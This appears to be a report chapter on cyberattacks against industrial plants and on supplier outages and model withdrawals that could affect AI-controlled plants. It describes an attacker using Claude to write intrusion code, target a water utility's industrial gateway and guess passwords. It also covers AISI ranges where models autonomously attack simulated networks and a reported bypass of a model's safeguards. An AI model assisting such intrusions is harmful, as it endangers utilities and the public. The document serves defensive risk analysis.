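In December 2015, attackers used stolen remote-access logins to get into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors and open circuit breakers, cutting power to part of the country. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the outage affected 250,000 people. Engineers restored power within hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour in an attack using malware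 that could send such commands automatically. Both outages were short because staff could still operate the grid without its computers. Ukrainian and US investigators reconstructed the 2015 attack, and the security companies ESET and Dragos analysed the 2016 malware.

Several later attacks required little more than finding a control system on the internet. Ginter and colleagues record that in 2025 hacktivists opened the gates of a Norwegian dam for several hours and stopped a small hydroelectric plant in Poland. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for the attack on the dam, which caused no injuries. Attackers had already used this method in the United States. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* describes an Iranian group that compromised Israeli-made controllers in several US states from November 2023 and left a political message on their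 screens. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the group also reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*.

The attackers who struck an Israeli food producer in May 2026 did far more damage. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports the findings of Profero, the security firm that handled the response. Profero blames an Iranian state-directed group. The attackers entered the company's network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. They changed setpoints, alarm limits and protection limits on the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, and engineers corrected these the same night.

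On the newer system, the attackers also erased the controller's configuration and forced valves open. Liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors, which are built to handle gas, and destroyed three of them. The attackers had also changed the controller's login, so the engineers couldn't intervene. To recover, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel and redefine it in the controller, which took most of a week. Cooling Post has since reported a second wave of attacks on supermarket refrigeration across Europe.

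Refrigeration is also a containment problem, because the pipes and vessels hold carbon dioxide under high pressure. The protection limits in the controller were useless once the attackers could edit them. The relief valves worked, but they keep a vessel from bursting by releasing some of its contents, and here they vented the carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. In a plant that holds ammonia or hydrogen sulphide, the same kind of release could injure people unless the outlet leads to equipment that burns or washes the gas.

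### Poland, December 2025

The best-documented recent attacks took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, covers attacks on wind and solar farms, a large heat-and-power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds an attack on a smaller heat-and-power plant, which took more than three months to investigate.

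| Energy site | What the attackers did | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the grid operator | The grid operator lost remote control, but generation continued |
| Plant that heats nearly half a million customers' premises | Tried to wipe data across the company's network | None, because security software blocked the malware |
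| Plant that heats 50,000 residents' homes | Stopped PLCs and locked staff out of them | A steam turbine and the water treatment stopped briefly, but heat supply continued |

The attackers reached the farms through remote-access devices exposed to the internet that required only a password. Many of the controllers behind them still had factory passwords. On most of the farms, the attackers replaced the controllers' built-in software with a damaged version that made them restart endlessly. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

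Newer versions of the controllers could check a digital signature before accepting software, but nobody had switched this check on, and a flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. A plant that receives signed AI models could make the same mistake, because the signature helps only if the computer that loads the model refuses unsigned ones.

The attackers reached the smaller heating plant from a wind farm. There they got into a private mobile network that the grid operator managed, and from that network into a PLC at the heating plant that had a modem and a factory password. The mobile network was misconfigured to let any device on it connect to any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, and found the same misconfiguration to be common in Poland. Once behind the plant's firewall, the attackers also tried to log in to it, but failed.

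The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On the morning of the attack, they stopped several PLCs and set passwords on them. Staff began the recovery about half an hour after the attack started, while the attackers were still connected. The staff reset the PLCs and loaded backups of the control programs, which kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs. Maintenance was under way at the time, so the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others; otherwise, the turbine stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's error.

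CERT Polska advises plants to trust such a private network no more than the internet if they can't check its configuration. The same advice applies to a connection that an AI supplier manages. A plant with an AI controller also needs clean backups of both the approved model and the PLC programs. Without the model backup, it can restore only its conventional controls.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos, with moderate confidence, blame a different group. The disagreement does not affect the technical findings, which several of the equipment manufacturers confirmed independently.

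### An attack on a safety system

An attacker who can also disable a plant's safety system can do more damage. In 2017, attackers tried this at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They got into the workstation that engineers used to program the safety system, and from there used malware called Triton to rewrite the program in the safety controllers. The controllers had redundant processors that compared their copies of the program, and when the copies failed this check, the controllers shut the process down. The plant owner's investigation of the shutdown revealed the attack. FireEye, the security company that worked on the case, published its findings in December 2017.

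The attackers never revealed what they meant to do next. If the change had succeeded, the plant could have kept producing normally with its automatic protection disabled, and nobody would have noticed until the process crossed a limit. The safety system worked separately from the ordinary controls, but the attackers could reach both over a network. The independent switch that cuts off the tank's inflow at 90% protects the tank only if nobody can reprogram it from the same network as the valve.

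### Falsified engineering calculations

None of the attacks recorded here involved an unauthorised change to an AI model. The closest precedent is fast16, malware that altered the results of engineering simulations. Its main parts date from 2005, and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, first described it in detail in *fast16* (2026). The group found that the malware spread between Windows computers with weak administrator passwords and changed certain simulation programs as the computer loaded them.

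Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that the malware's changes affected only simulations of high explosives, and that the attackers were targeting simulated nuclear detonations. The malware had separate changes for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers kept up with their target's updates. According to Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the false data would have shown too little pressure in the uranium core during a simulated test. Engineers could then have spent months trying to fix a design that had nothing wrong with it.

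Iran was the likely target. Reversemode (2026) considers it plausible that Iranian scientists relied on one of the affected programs at the time. But SentinelLABS names no confirmed victim, and nobody has established what effect the false results had or what ended the operation. The component that altered the programs doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, so it would eventually have stopped working as targets moved to newer computers.

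Engineers who doubt a simulation normally repeat it on another computer. SentinelLABS points out that fast16 would have spread to other computers on the same network, making the second result more likely to match the first. An independent check would have required a computer that the malware couldn't reach.

The same weakness could affect a controller like Yokkaichi's, which learned on a simulator. If malware falsified the simulator's results, an acceptance test on the same simulator would miss the problem, as with a poisoned recording. Checking a fingerprint of the simulator's files might not help either, because Fast16 made its changes in the computer's memory and left the program file on the disk intact. SolarWinds and other compromised software updates instead delivered the harmful change in a file from the supplier. Repeating a fixed set of test calculations would also miss changes like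 Fast16's unless one of the tests met the conditions that activate the malware, as with a backdoor that needs a trigger.

All the controllers in these attacks were conventional. That is weak evidence that AI controllers are safe, because few plants have one and most incident reports are too brief to show whether a learned model was involved. Most of the recorded methods would need little adaptation to work against AI controllers. At a plant like Yokkaichi, an attacker with the login for the AI station could send commands to the valves without knowing anything about machine learning.

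### Is plant knowledge the scarce ingredient?

Control systems are evidently easy for attackers to get into. According to United24 Media, Poland's security agency said that unknown attackers breached water treatment plants in five Polish towns in 2025. Between September and November that year, the network company Cato counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial controllers at 14,426 internet addresses. The attempts to write data all came from one machine. Yet Ginter and colleagues found only 57 attacks with physical effects in all of 2025.

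Help Net Security attributes the gap to attackers' limited knowledge of industrial plants. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but few attackers know which command would wreck the equipment. The Israeli refrigeration attack fits this explanation because the attackers had to know how carbon dioxide behaves in a compressor. The argument draws on a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky, whose researchers describe many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

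The main example of a clumsy attempt is ZionSiphon, malware that was aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants and meant to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure. The security company Darktrace found that an error in how ZionSiphon checks for the right target makes it delete itself before it does anything. Only the code that spreads it on USB drives works. The code that should change the chlorine dose just adds text to a file, and the code for communicating with industrial equipment is incomplete.

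ZionSiphon is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. The malware deletes itself because of a programming mistake unrelated to water treatment, and its developers knew that too much chlorine is dangerous. They may have left the rest unwritten because they didn't understand the equipment, but they may equally have abandoned the project or released it too early.

How much knowledge an attacker needs also depends on the aim. At the smaller Polish heating plant, the attackers halted a turbine by stopping its controllers, which requires very little knowledge of steam systems. Destroying a compressor takes some knowledge of refrigeration engineering, and hiding the damage takes even more expertise, as Stuxnet and the theory of covert attacks both suggest. Attackers' lack of plant knowledge could therefore explain why destructive and hidden attacks are rare, but it doesn't protect a plant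 from a simple shutdown. For some containment systems, such as a negative-pressure laboratory, a shutdown is dangerous in itself.

Attackers' motives may matter as much as their knowledge. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals have little interest in physical harm, because hurting people is bad for business. States may hold back for fear of retaliation. CERT Polska found that the attackers could have interrupted generation at the wind farms but didn't. They may not have known how, or they may have wanted only to cut the connection.

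The shortage may be easing. Dragos says several groups now study how control loops work and steal configuration files and alarm data, TechTarget reports. One of them, which Dragos calls Kamacite, mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025, according to CIO Influence. Dragos says this removes the last practical barrier to physical attacks. That is a strong claim from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the number of attacks has stayed flat, which doesn't yet support it. But mapping is preparation, so any resulting attacks would come later.

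### What AI has done for attackers so far

Analysts disagree about which attackers AI will help most, but they are considering different uses of it. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries that anyone determined enough can now learn about control loops by feeding process manuals and technical drawings into an AI model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects machine-learning models of industrial processes to reduce the number of failed attacks by advanced groups but not to improve the operations of less capable ones. A predictive model of a particular plant is useful only to someone who has already obtained the plant's data, whereas a chatbot that explains a manual helps a beginner.

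CSET therefore recommends better protection for the past readings in a plant's historian. It also warns that attackers could train a model on these readings to generate false ones, as some of the testbed experiments later did. At a plant with an AI controller, any copy of the readings that the supplier holds would need the same protection.

The best-described case of AI use in an industrial intrusion is from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility, and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Claude wrote and refined a 17,000-line program for exploring the network. Claude also identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, although the attacker had until then been looking for data to steal.

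Claude tried lists of likely passwords on the gateway, but the attack failed because the utility had chosen its passwords well. Dragos, which examined the intrusion with the security firm Gambit, found no evidence that the attacker had compromised OT. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that, according to Dragos, the AI models sped up methods that were already public but invented no new ones.

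To recognise the industrial gateway in Monterrey, Claude had to know what such products are called and what they do. The attacker never got far enough to need knowledge of the plant itself, such as which valve would flood which basin. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in arguing that Claude supplied the plant knowledge that attackers usually lack. The attack does show that AI can lead an ordinary data thief to attempt an industrial attack. Operators can no longer assume that intruders in the office network won't notice the route to the plant.

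The US government reported wider use of AI in August 2026. A joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and other agencies warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in sectors such as water, energy, food and manufacturing (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). Most of the targeted controllers are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. Once inside, the attackers use AI to help build tools that look like legitimate monitoring software and can read and change a controller's program.

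The agencies think the attackers are mainly gathering information for later attacks. They read data from controllers to understand the plants and practise on particular controller models. The advisory supports the view that plant knowledge is scarce, since the attackers are working to acquire it, but also suggests that AI may help them do so. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no physical damage from the scripts. It relays a warning that owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because an integrator or service provider set up the remote access.

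Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, told the magazine that the main lesson is still to block access to critical systems. The other cases support his view. Good passwords were enough to stop an AI-assisted attacker in Monterrey, while attackers with no known AI help got into dozens of Polish sites by using default passwords.

### AISI's simulated industrial attack

The attackers in these cases used AI as an assistant, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a model can get by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates the length, in human expert time, of the security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Two models released after February, Claude Mythos Preview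 and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

Those tasks are short and self-contained. AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is an attack on a simulated industrial control system. A new version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a model's capabilities can change in ways that matter to defenders without a change in its name.

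Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt on its ranges and expects that larger budgets would probably improve performance.

The model starts inside the network in these ranges, and nobody tries to detect or remove it. The break-in and the defence have both affected the outcome of real attacks. In Monterrey, the attacker never got through the gateway. At the large Polish heating plant, security software blocked the malware, and at the smaller one, staff were reloading their controllers while the attackers were still connected. An undefended range also doesn't penalise a model for using noisy methods that would set off alarms elsewhere.

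But some real sites are not much better defended. The Polish wind farms had unstaffed substations, factory-set passwords and no second login step, so AISI's test conditions may be closer to those at such sites than to those at a large chemical plant. Physical equipment adds a difficulty that a simulated network can't fully reproduce, because a model that has taken over every computer would still need information about what will break a particular compressor. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its ranges to find out.

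## Supplier outages, withdrawals and hidden functions

A plant can lose its AI controller without anyone attacking it. A cloud provider's data centre may fail, a supplier may send out a bad update, a developer may withdraw a model, or a manufacturer may switch off equipment it sold long ago. The recorded cases come mostly from banks, offices, homes and solar installations, so the consequences for an AI-controlled plant must be inferred.

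### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began to fail. A region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider runs as a unit. The outage lasted about 14.5 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that keeps network addresses up to date.

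Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of the computers behind it. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on, and its addresses change constantly. One program writes plans listing the current addresses. Three others apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one fails. Each checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force.

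That night one of the three copies was running unusually slowly. While it was still working, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy's check was by then out of date, so it wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up then deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the database in the region. The software could not repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Running three copies protected AWS against the failure of any one of them, but it also allowed two to work at the same time, which caused the outage.

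Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, and after-effects accounted for most of the rest of the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it became too overloaded to make progress as it tried to reconnect. AWS had no established procedure for this. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon.

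An AI controller on one of those running servers might have kept working as long as it didn't need the database. If the plant's staff had shut the controller down to clear the fault, as people often do, they might have waited half a day to restart it.

Running systems outside Virginia protected customers only partly. Some could not sign in to manage their systems in other regions. In every region, users of an AWS data-analysis service could not run queries with one type of login, because a defect made the service rely on systems in Virginia. For almost three hours, customers also couldn't open a support case. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but one component there returned invalid data that blocked legitimate users. A plant in Europe could therefore have depended on Virginia without anyone on site knowing.

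The physical effects that made the news were in homes. Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* includes smart beds and cat litter boxes. The beds, made by Eight Sleep, control their temperature and tilt through the cloud. Some stuck upright and others overheated, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025). One owner's bed stayed nine degrees above room temperature. Eight Sleep had no offline mode and promised to build one overnight, according to MacTrast's *aws outage caused 2000 smart beds to overheat* (2025). The 2000 in that title is probably the price in dollars.

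The owner's bed apparently kept its last setting when the connection failed. A drain valve that did the same would be safe only while the inflow stayed constant. If the valve keeps draining 3% of the tank's capacity a minute and the inflow rises to 3.5%, the water level rises from 60% to the independent switch's 90% threshold in an hour.

### The London generators that did not start

On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in London lost power because a PLC did not start its diesel generators (Google Cloud, 2026). The building has two mains feeds, A and B, and batteries that last about five minutes, which should be long enough for the PLC to detect a power cut and start the generators. Technicians had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was carrying the whole load. At 06:53 an underground cable fault cut feed A. The batteries ran out, and by 07:00 the servers were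 off.

The PLC's voltage sensors sat on the mains side of the breakers. Feed B was still live as far as the open breaker, so its sensor correctly reported a voltage, and the PLC's program treated this as proof that the building had power. A second, reserve PLC ran the same program on the same sensors, so it failed in the same way. When staff tried to switch the load over remotely, the PLC blocked them because of the same reading. They then connected a standby mains supply, which restored power at 07:54.

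The effect was the same as false data injection, although nobody had injected anything and every sensor was working. If we count independent paths to a controller, as Fawzi and colleagues' theorem suggests, the two PLCs were no better than one. The generators would have started if the program had also checked the breaker's position, and Google has since added that check.

The site tested its generators quarterly, and feed B was under repair because a test six days earlier had found problems. But the tests evidently had not covered one feed failing while the other was disconnected. Google has since run tests at full load and now has staff practise the emergency procedure twice every shift.

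Service did not resume as soon as power returned, because storage devices that had lost power abruptly needed time to recover. Google puts the disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* gives about eight hours, counting until Google declared the incident over. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, and the video system for remote court hearings failed. ITPro lists no industrial plants among those affected.

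The power cut affected only one of the region's three zones, which are meant to fail separately. But customers' systems moved to the other two zones all at once and used up the spare capacity there, so some of the moves failed. One database service's standby copies took up to 95 minutes to begin taking over. A controller that waited 95 minutes for that database would have missed about six valve adjustments at the Yokkaichi operators' old pace of one every 15 minutes. London is also Google's only cloud region in the UK, according to Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026). A plant that has to keep its data in the UK could not have moved to another Google region.

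### How often regions fail, and how few there are

The longest outages of 2026 lasted most of a day. The table's figures come from Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), which took them from a tracker run by Control Plane, a company that sells software for spreading services across several clouds.

| Date in 2026 | Region | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 February | Microsoft Azure, West US | 20 h 26 min | Power or cooling |
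| 24 April | Microsoft Azure, East US | 11 h 52 min | Software or automation |
| 7–8 May | AWS, Northern Virginia | 21 h 30 min | Overheating and loss of power |
| 29–30 May | Microsoft Azure, West US 2 | 22 h 6 min | Lightning, which upset the cooling |
| 15–16 July | Google Cloud, Netherlands | 14 h 55 min | Power or cooling |
| 20 October | Google Cloud, London | 6 h 8 min | Power, and generators that did not start |

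Power or cooling failed in five of the six. A data centre is itself an industrial plant with its own PLCs and cooling loops, so an operator who moves a controller to the cloud also depends on them.

The table omits two further outages because they had not ended by 10 November. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS's regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS has said that neither region can reliably support customers' applications, and some data stored only there could not be recovered. A plant that kept its only copy of an approved model in one of these regions might have lost it permanently.

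Control Plane counted 18 major outages at the four largest providers it follows between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since the start of 2020, so the previous six years averaged about seven a year. The rise may be real, but it could also reflect more thorough tracking. In TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026*, Forrester analyst Lee Sustar predicted at least two multi-day outages because providers were spending on data centres for AI while older equipment decayed. Two such outages did happen, but drones caused them, so they do little to support his explanation.

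Outages also cluster by region. Of the 18 major events that AWS listed between 2011 and October 2025, 11 were in US East, its oldest region and one that many other services depend on. The count therefore doesn't show that AWS maintains the region badly, but it does suggest that an operator should ask whether a supplier's software runs there.

AWS has about 30% of the cloud market, according to ABC News figures cited by Tom's Guide. International Business Times' *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* puts the combined share of AWS, Microsoft and Google above 62% but cites no source. Neither figure measures how many industrial plants rely on these companies. A plant may rely on one without having a contract with it, because its AI supplier rents servers there. After the London outage, Scott Dawson, who heads the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier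 uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Plant operators could ask whether their main and backup AI suppliers share infrastructure in the same way.

The people handling an outage may also depend on the failed supplier. On 12 November 2026, an outage at Microsoft disrupted email and video meetings for more than 12 hours, and Microsoft acknowledged that some of its early repairs had not worked as expected. A plant that plans to reach its AI supplier through those services also needs the supplier's telephone number.

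### What 99.9% availability means

Suppose an AI controller needs four services: a network connection, a cloud server, a database and a hosted model. Each works 99.9% of the time, which means about 8.8 hours of outage a year. If any one of them fails, the controller stops. If the failures are independent, all four are working for a fraction

*0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996*

of the time, or 99.6%. The other 0.4% comes to about 35 hours a year.

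Services that share a cloud region do not fail independently, and the effect on outages depends on how the system combines them. The table gives the expected outage per year for two arrangements, assuming each individual service still works 99.9% of the time.

| Arrangement | Failures independent | Half of each service's outage time comes from a shared region | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four services, all necessary | 35 hours | 22 hours | 8.8 hours |
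| One service and a backup, either sufficient | 32 seconds | 4.4 hours | 8.8 hours |

Hosting the four necessary services in one region reduces total downtime, because their outages overlap. But sharing a region makes a backup much less useful. If two services fail independently, both are down at once for about half a minute a year. If a shared region causes even half of their outages, that rises to more than four hours, roughly 500 times as long. Separate locations are not always independent either. In London, one zone's failure overloaded its neighbours.

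The yearly average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A shift can learn to handle 35 one-hour interruptions, but a single 35-hour outage outlasts four eight-hour shifts. In TechRadar's *Not prepared for cloud outages*, the head of a software company cites a count by the risk firm Parametrix of 45 critical interruptions that together lasted over 150 hours, an average of more than three hours each. The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted as long as the total downtime that 99.9% availability allows in about 20 months.

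These percentages are usually targets that a provider promises to meet or else compensate customers for missing, and they cover technical faults. They don't cover the risk that a supplier will break its customers' computers with an update or withdraw the product.

### Faulty and compromised updates

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. TechTarget reports that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, and the failure disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. One estimate put the cost to the 500 largest US companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and someone had to repair them individually.

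PLCs rarely run Windows, so a plant's control loops would normally keep working after such an update. Operators' screens and engineers' workstations often do run Windows. If they failed, the plant could still be working normally, but nobody would be able to monitor it, and staff would have to decide whether to keep it running.

Attackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors networks, and added a backdoor to the updates it released from March 2020. SolarWinds didn't know, so it signed the updates as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised update, and the attackers used the backdoor against a much smaller number, including nine US government agencies. FireEye, which had investigated Triton, discovered the backdoor that December after finding intruders in its own network.

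| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | SolarWinds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mistake by the supplier | Intruder at the supplier |
| First sign | Computers crashed at once | None for about nine months |
| Would a week's delay have helped? | Yes, if it covered this kind of update | No |
| Would a quick trial on a spare computer have helped? | Yes | Probably not |

Installing every update a week late would have avoided the CrowdStrike crash, since the company withdrew the update the same morning. A plant would have had to wait until December to avoid the SolarWinds backdoor, leaving known flaws open in the meantime. A trial on a spare computer would have revealed CrowdStrike's mistake immediately, but a short trial would have missed the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. A short trial could also miss a backdoor in an AI model.

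Many CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one version behind, but their computers crashed anyway because the setting did not cover the faulty file, which CrowdStrike classed as new detection data and not as a new version of the program. An operator who delays updates therefore needs to find out which kinds of update the delay covers. A supplier of an AI controller might similarly delay new models but not changes to a model's settings or instructions.

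Customers of a hosted service cannot delay the supplier's changes, because they don't install them. On 20 February 2026, the internet company Cloudflare changed how its network manages addresses and in doing so mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses from the internet. Customers who used their own addresses lost service for up to about six hours, Financial Express reports.

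### When a developer withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its newest models the same day the company learned it had to withdraw them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or elsewhere, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, so it disabled both models for everyone.

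No customer could have predicted this from its own use of the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to look for software flaws, and the government treated the bypass as a national security issue. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws.

Fable 5 became available again to Anthropic's direct customers on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic said only that their access would return "as quickly as possible". If nothing else failed, a plant whose controller needed Fable 5 would have been available for about 95% of that year. The suspension lasted as long as the total downtime the four-service chain would have in 13 years.

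Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer could have switched to one within minutes. But a plant would have had no test results for the replacement. It would also have had to retest Fable 5 when it returned, because some answers under that name could now come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had added a filter that passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter targets requests about software flaws, so a question about a distillation column would seldom trigger it.

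Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the president and the Secretary of War announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Anthropic had no advance notice, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

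The government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, a judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the resulting ban remained in force. The ban covers only work for the Pentagon, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. A chemical company with no military customers can ignore it, but one that sells to a defence contractor needs legal advice.

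The appeals court's reasoning could apply to most AI developers, because most train their models to refuse some requests. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the judges found it sufficient that the company trains the model, has built restrictions into it, and could in theory send updates. They accepted that Anthropic may mean well, but held that its motives don't matter. A plant engineer might well agree with them about motives, because a model that refuses a command during a process upset has failed, whatever its developer intended.

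Commercial withdrawals tend to come with more warning. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming-tools company that SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the last day. The following month OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a model that can act through other software) for its most capable models. News agencies reported this as a pause in training. A customer whose system relied on tool use would have had to ask OpenAI whether the pause covered its own inference.

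Seventy-six days is plenty of time to change a programming tool, but it is less than half the length of the six-month review at Yokkaichi. Of these notice periods, only the Pentagon's 180 days would cover a review that long, and it would leave no time to build anything. A plant that has the model on its own computer can keep using it after the developer stops selling it, unless the software has to contact the developer for permission to run.

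### Undocumented parts in solar inverters

A supplier can also keep access to equipment after selling it, and the buyer may not know. The most discussed example is the solar inverter, which turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Manufacturers connect to inverters remotely to update and maintain them, and power companies usually install firewalls to limit those connections.

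In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found some Chinese-made inverters containing communication devices that the product documents did not list. Over the previous nine months, they had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A radio gives the equipment its own connection to the outside, which a firewall on the plant's network can't block.

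The evidence for this is thin because Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Without a make and model, nobody else can repeat the inspection. The two people warned that the parts could let someone bypass firewalls, with potentially catastrophic results, but Reuters reported no case of anyone using them. A manufacturer may simply have bought a standard circuit board with a radio on it and not mentioned the radio in the manual. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious, but that buyers need to know about them.

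The report named no manufacturer in connection with these parts, so no company has had a specific accusation to answer. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of China's achievements in infrastructure.

There is better evidence that somebody has switched inverters off remotely. Three people told Reuters that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Sol-Ark treated the incident as real in its reply, saying that it did not comment on its relations with vendors and had no control over inverters sold under other brands, "as was the case in the November 2024 situation". Deye did not respond to Reuters, which could not establish how many inverters had stopped or whether the grid had been harmed.

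If the account is right, a business dispute was enough to get other people's equipment shut down, and the shutdown could have been made through the ordinary maintenance connection, without a hidden radio. An operator worried about an AI supplier can therefore start by finding out what the supplier could change or stop through the connections in the contract. Looking for secret components is much harder, and a software bill of materials would not list a hidden radio because it covers only the programs in a product.

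### Who could run a plant by hand

How much a lost supplier matters depends on how long the plant can run without it. A survey by the SANS Institute, a US organisation that trains security staff, suggests that most plants could not do so for long, since only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) describes a paper that cites the survey, written by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of companies that sell industrial security.

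The IT Nerd does not give the year or size of that survey. SANS surveys the industry regularly, and more than 330 industrial security professionals answered the survey reported in SANS Institute (2025). In a random sample of that size, a 15% result would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

But the sample is unlikely to be random. Plants with nobody in charge of security are less likely to respond, which probably makes the industry look better prepared than it is. But security staff don't operate the valves, and they may underestimate what an experienced shift can do. The word "fully" also excludes a plant that could run at half its normal output for a month. The coalition that quotes the 15% has a reason to prefer a low figure, because its paper calls for better cybersecurity funding.

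An earlier result sounds much more reassuring. In 2023, 56% of organisations told SANS Institute that they had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The two figures are compatible, because a practised plan may cover only one shift and the 2023 question also counted reduced operation. The difference is therefore not evidence that plants have become less prepared.

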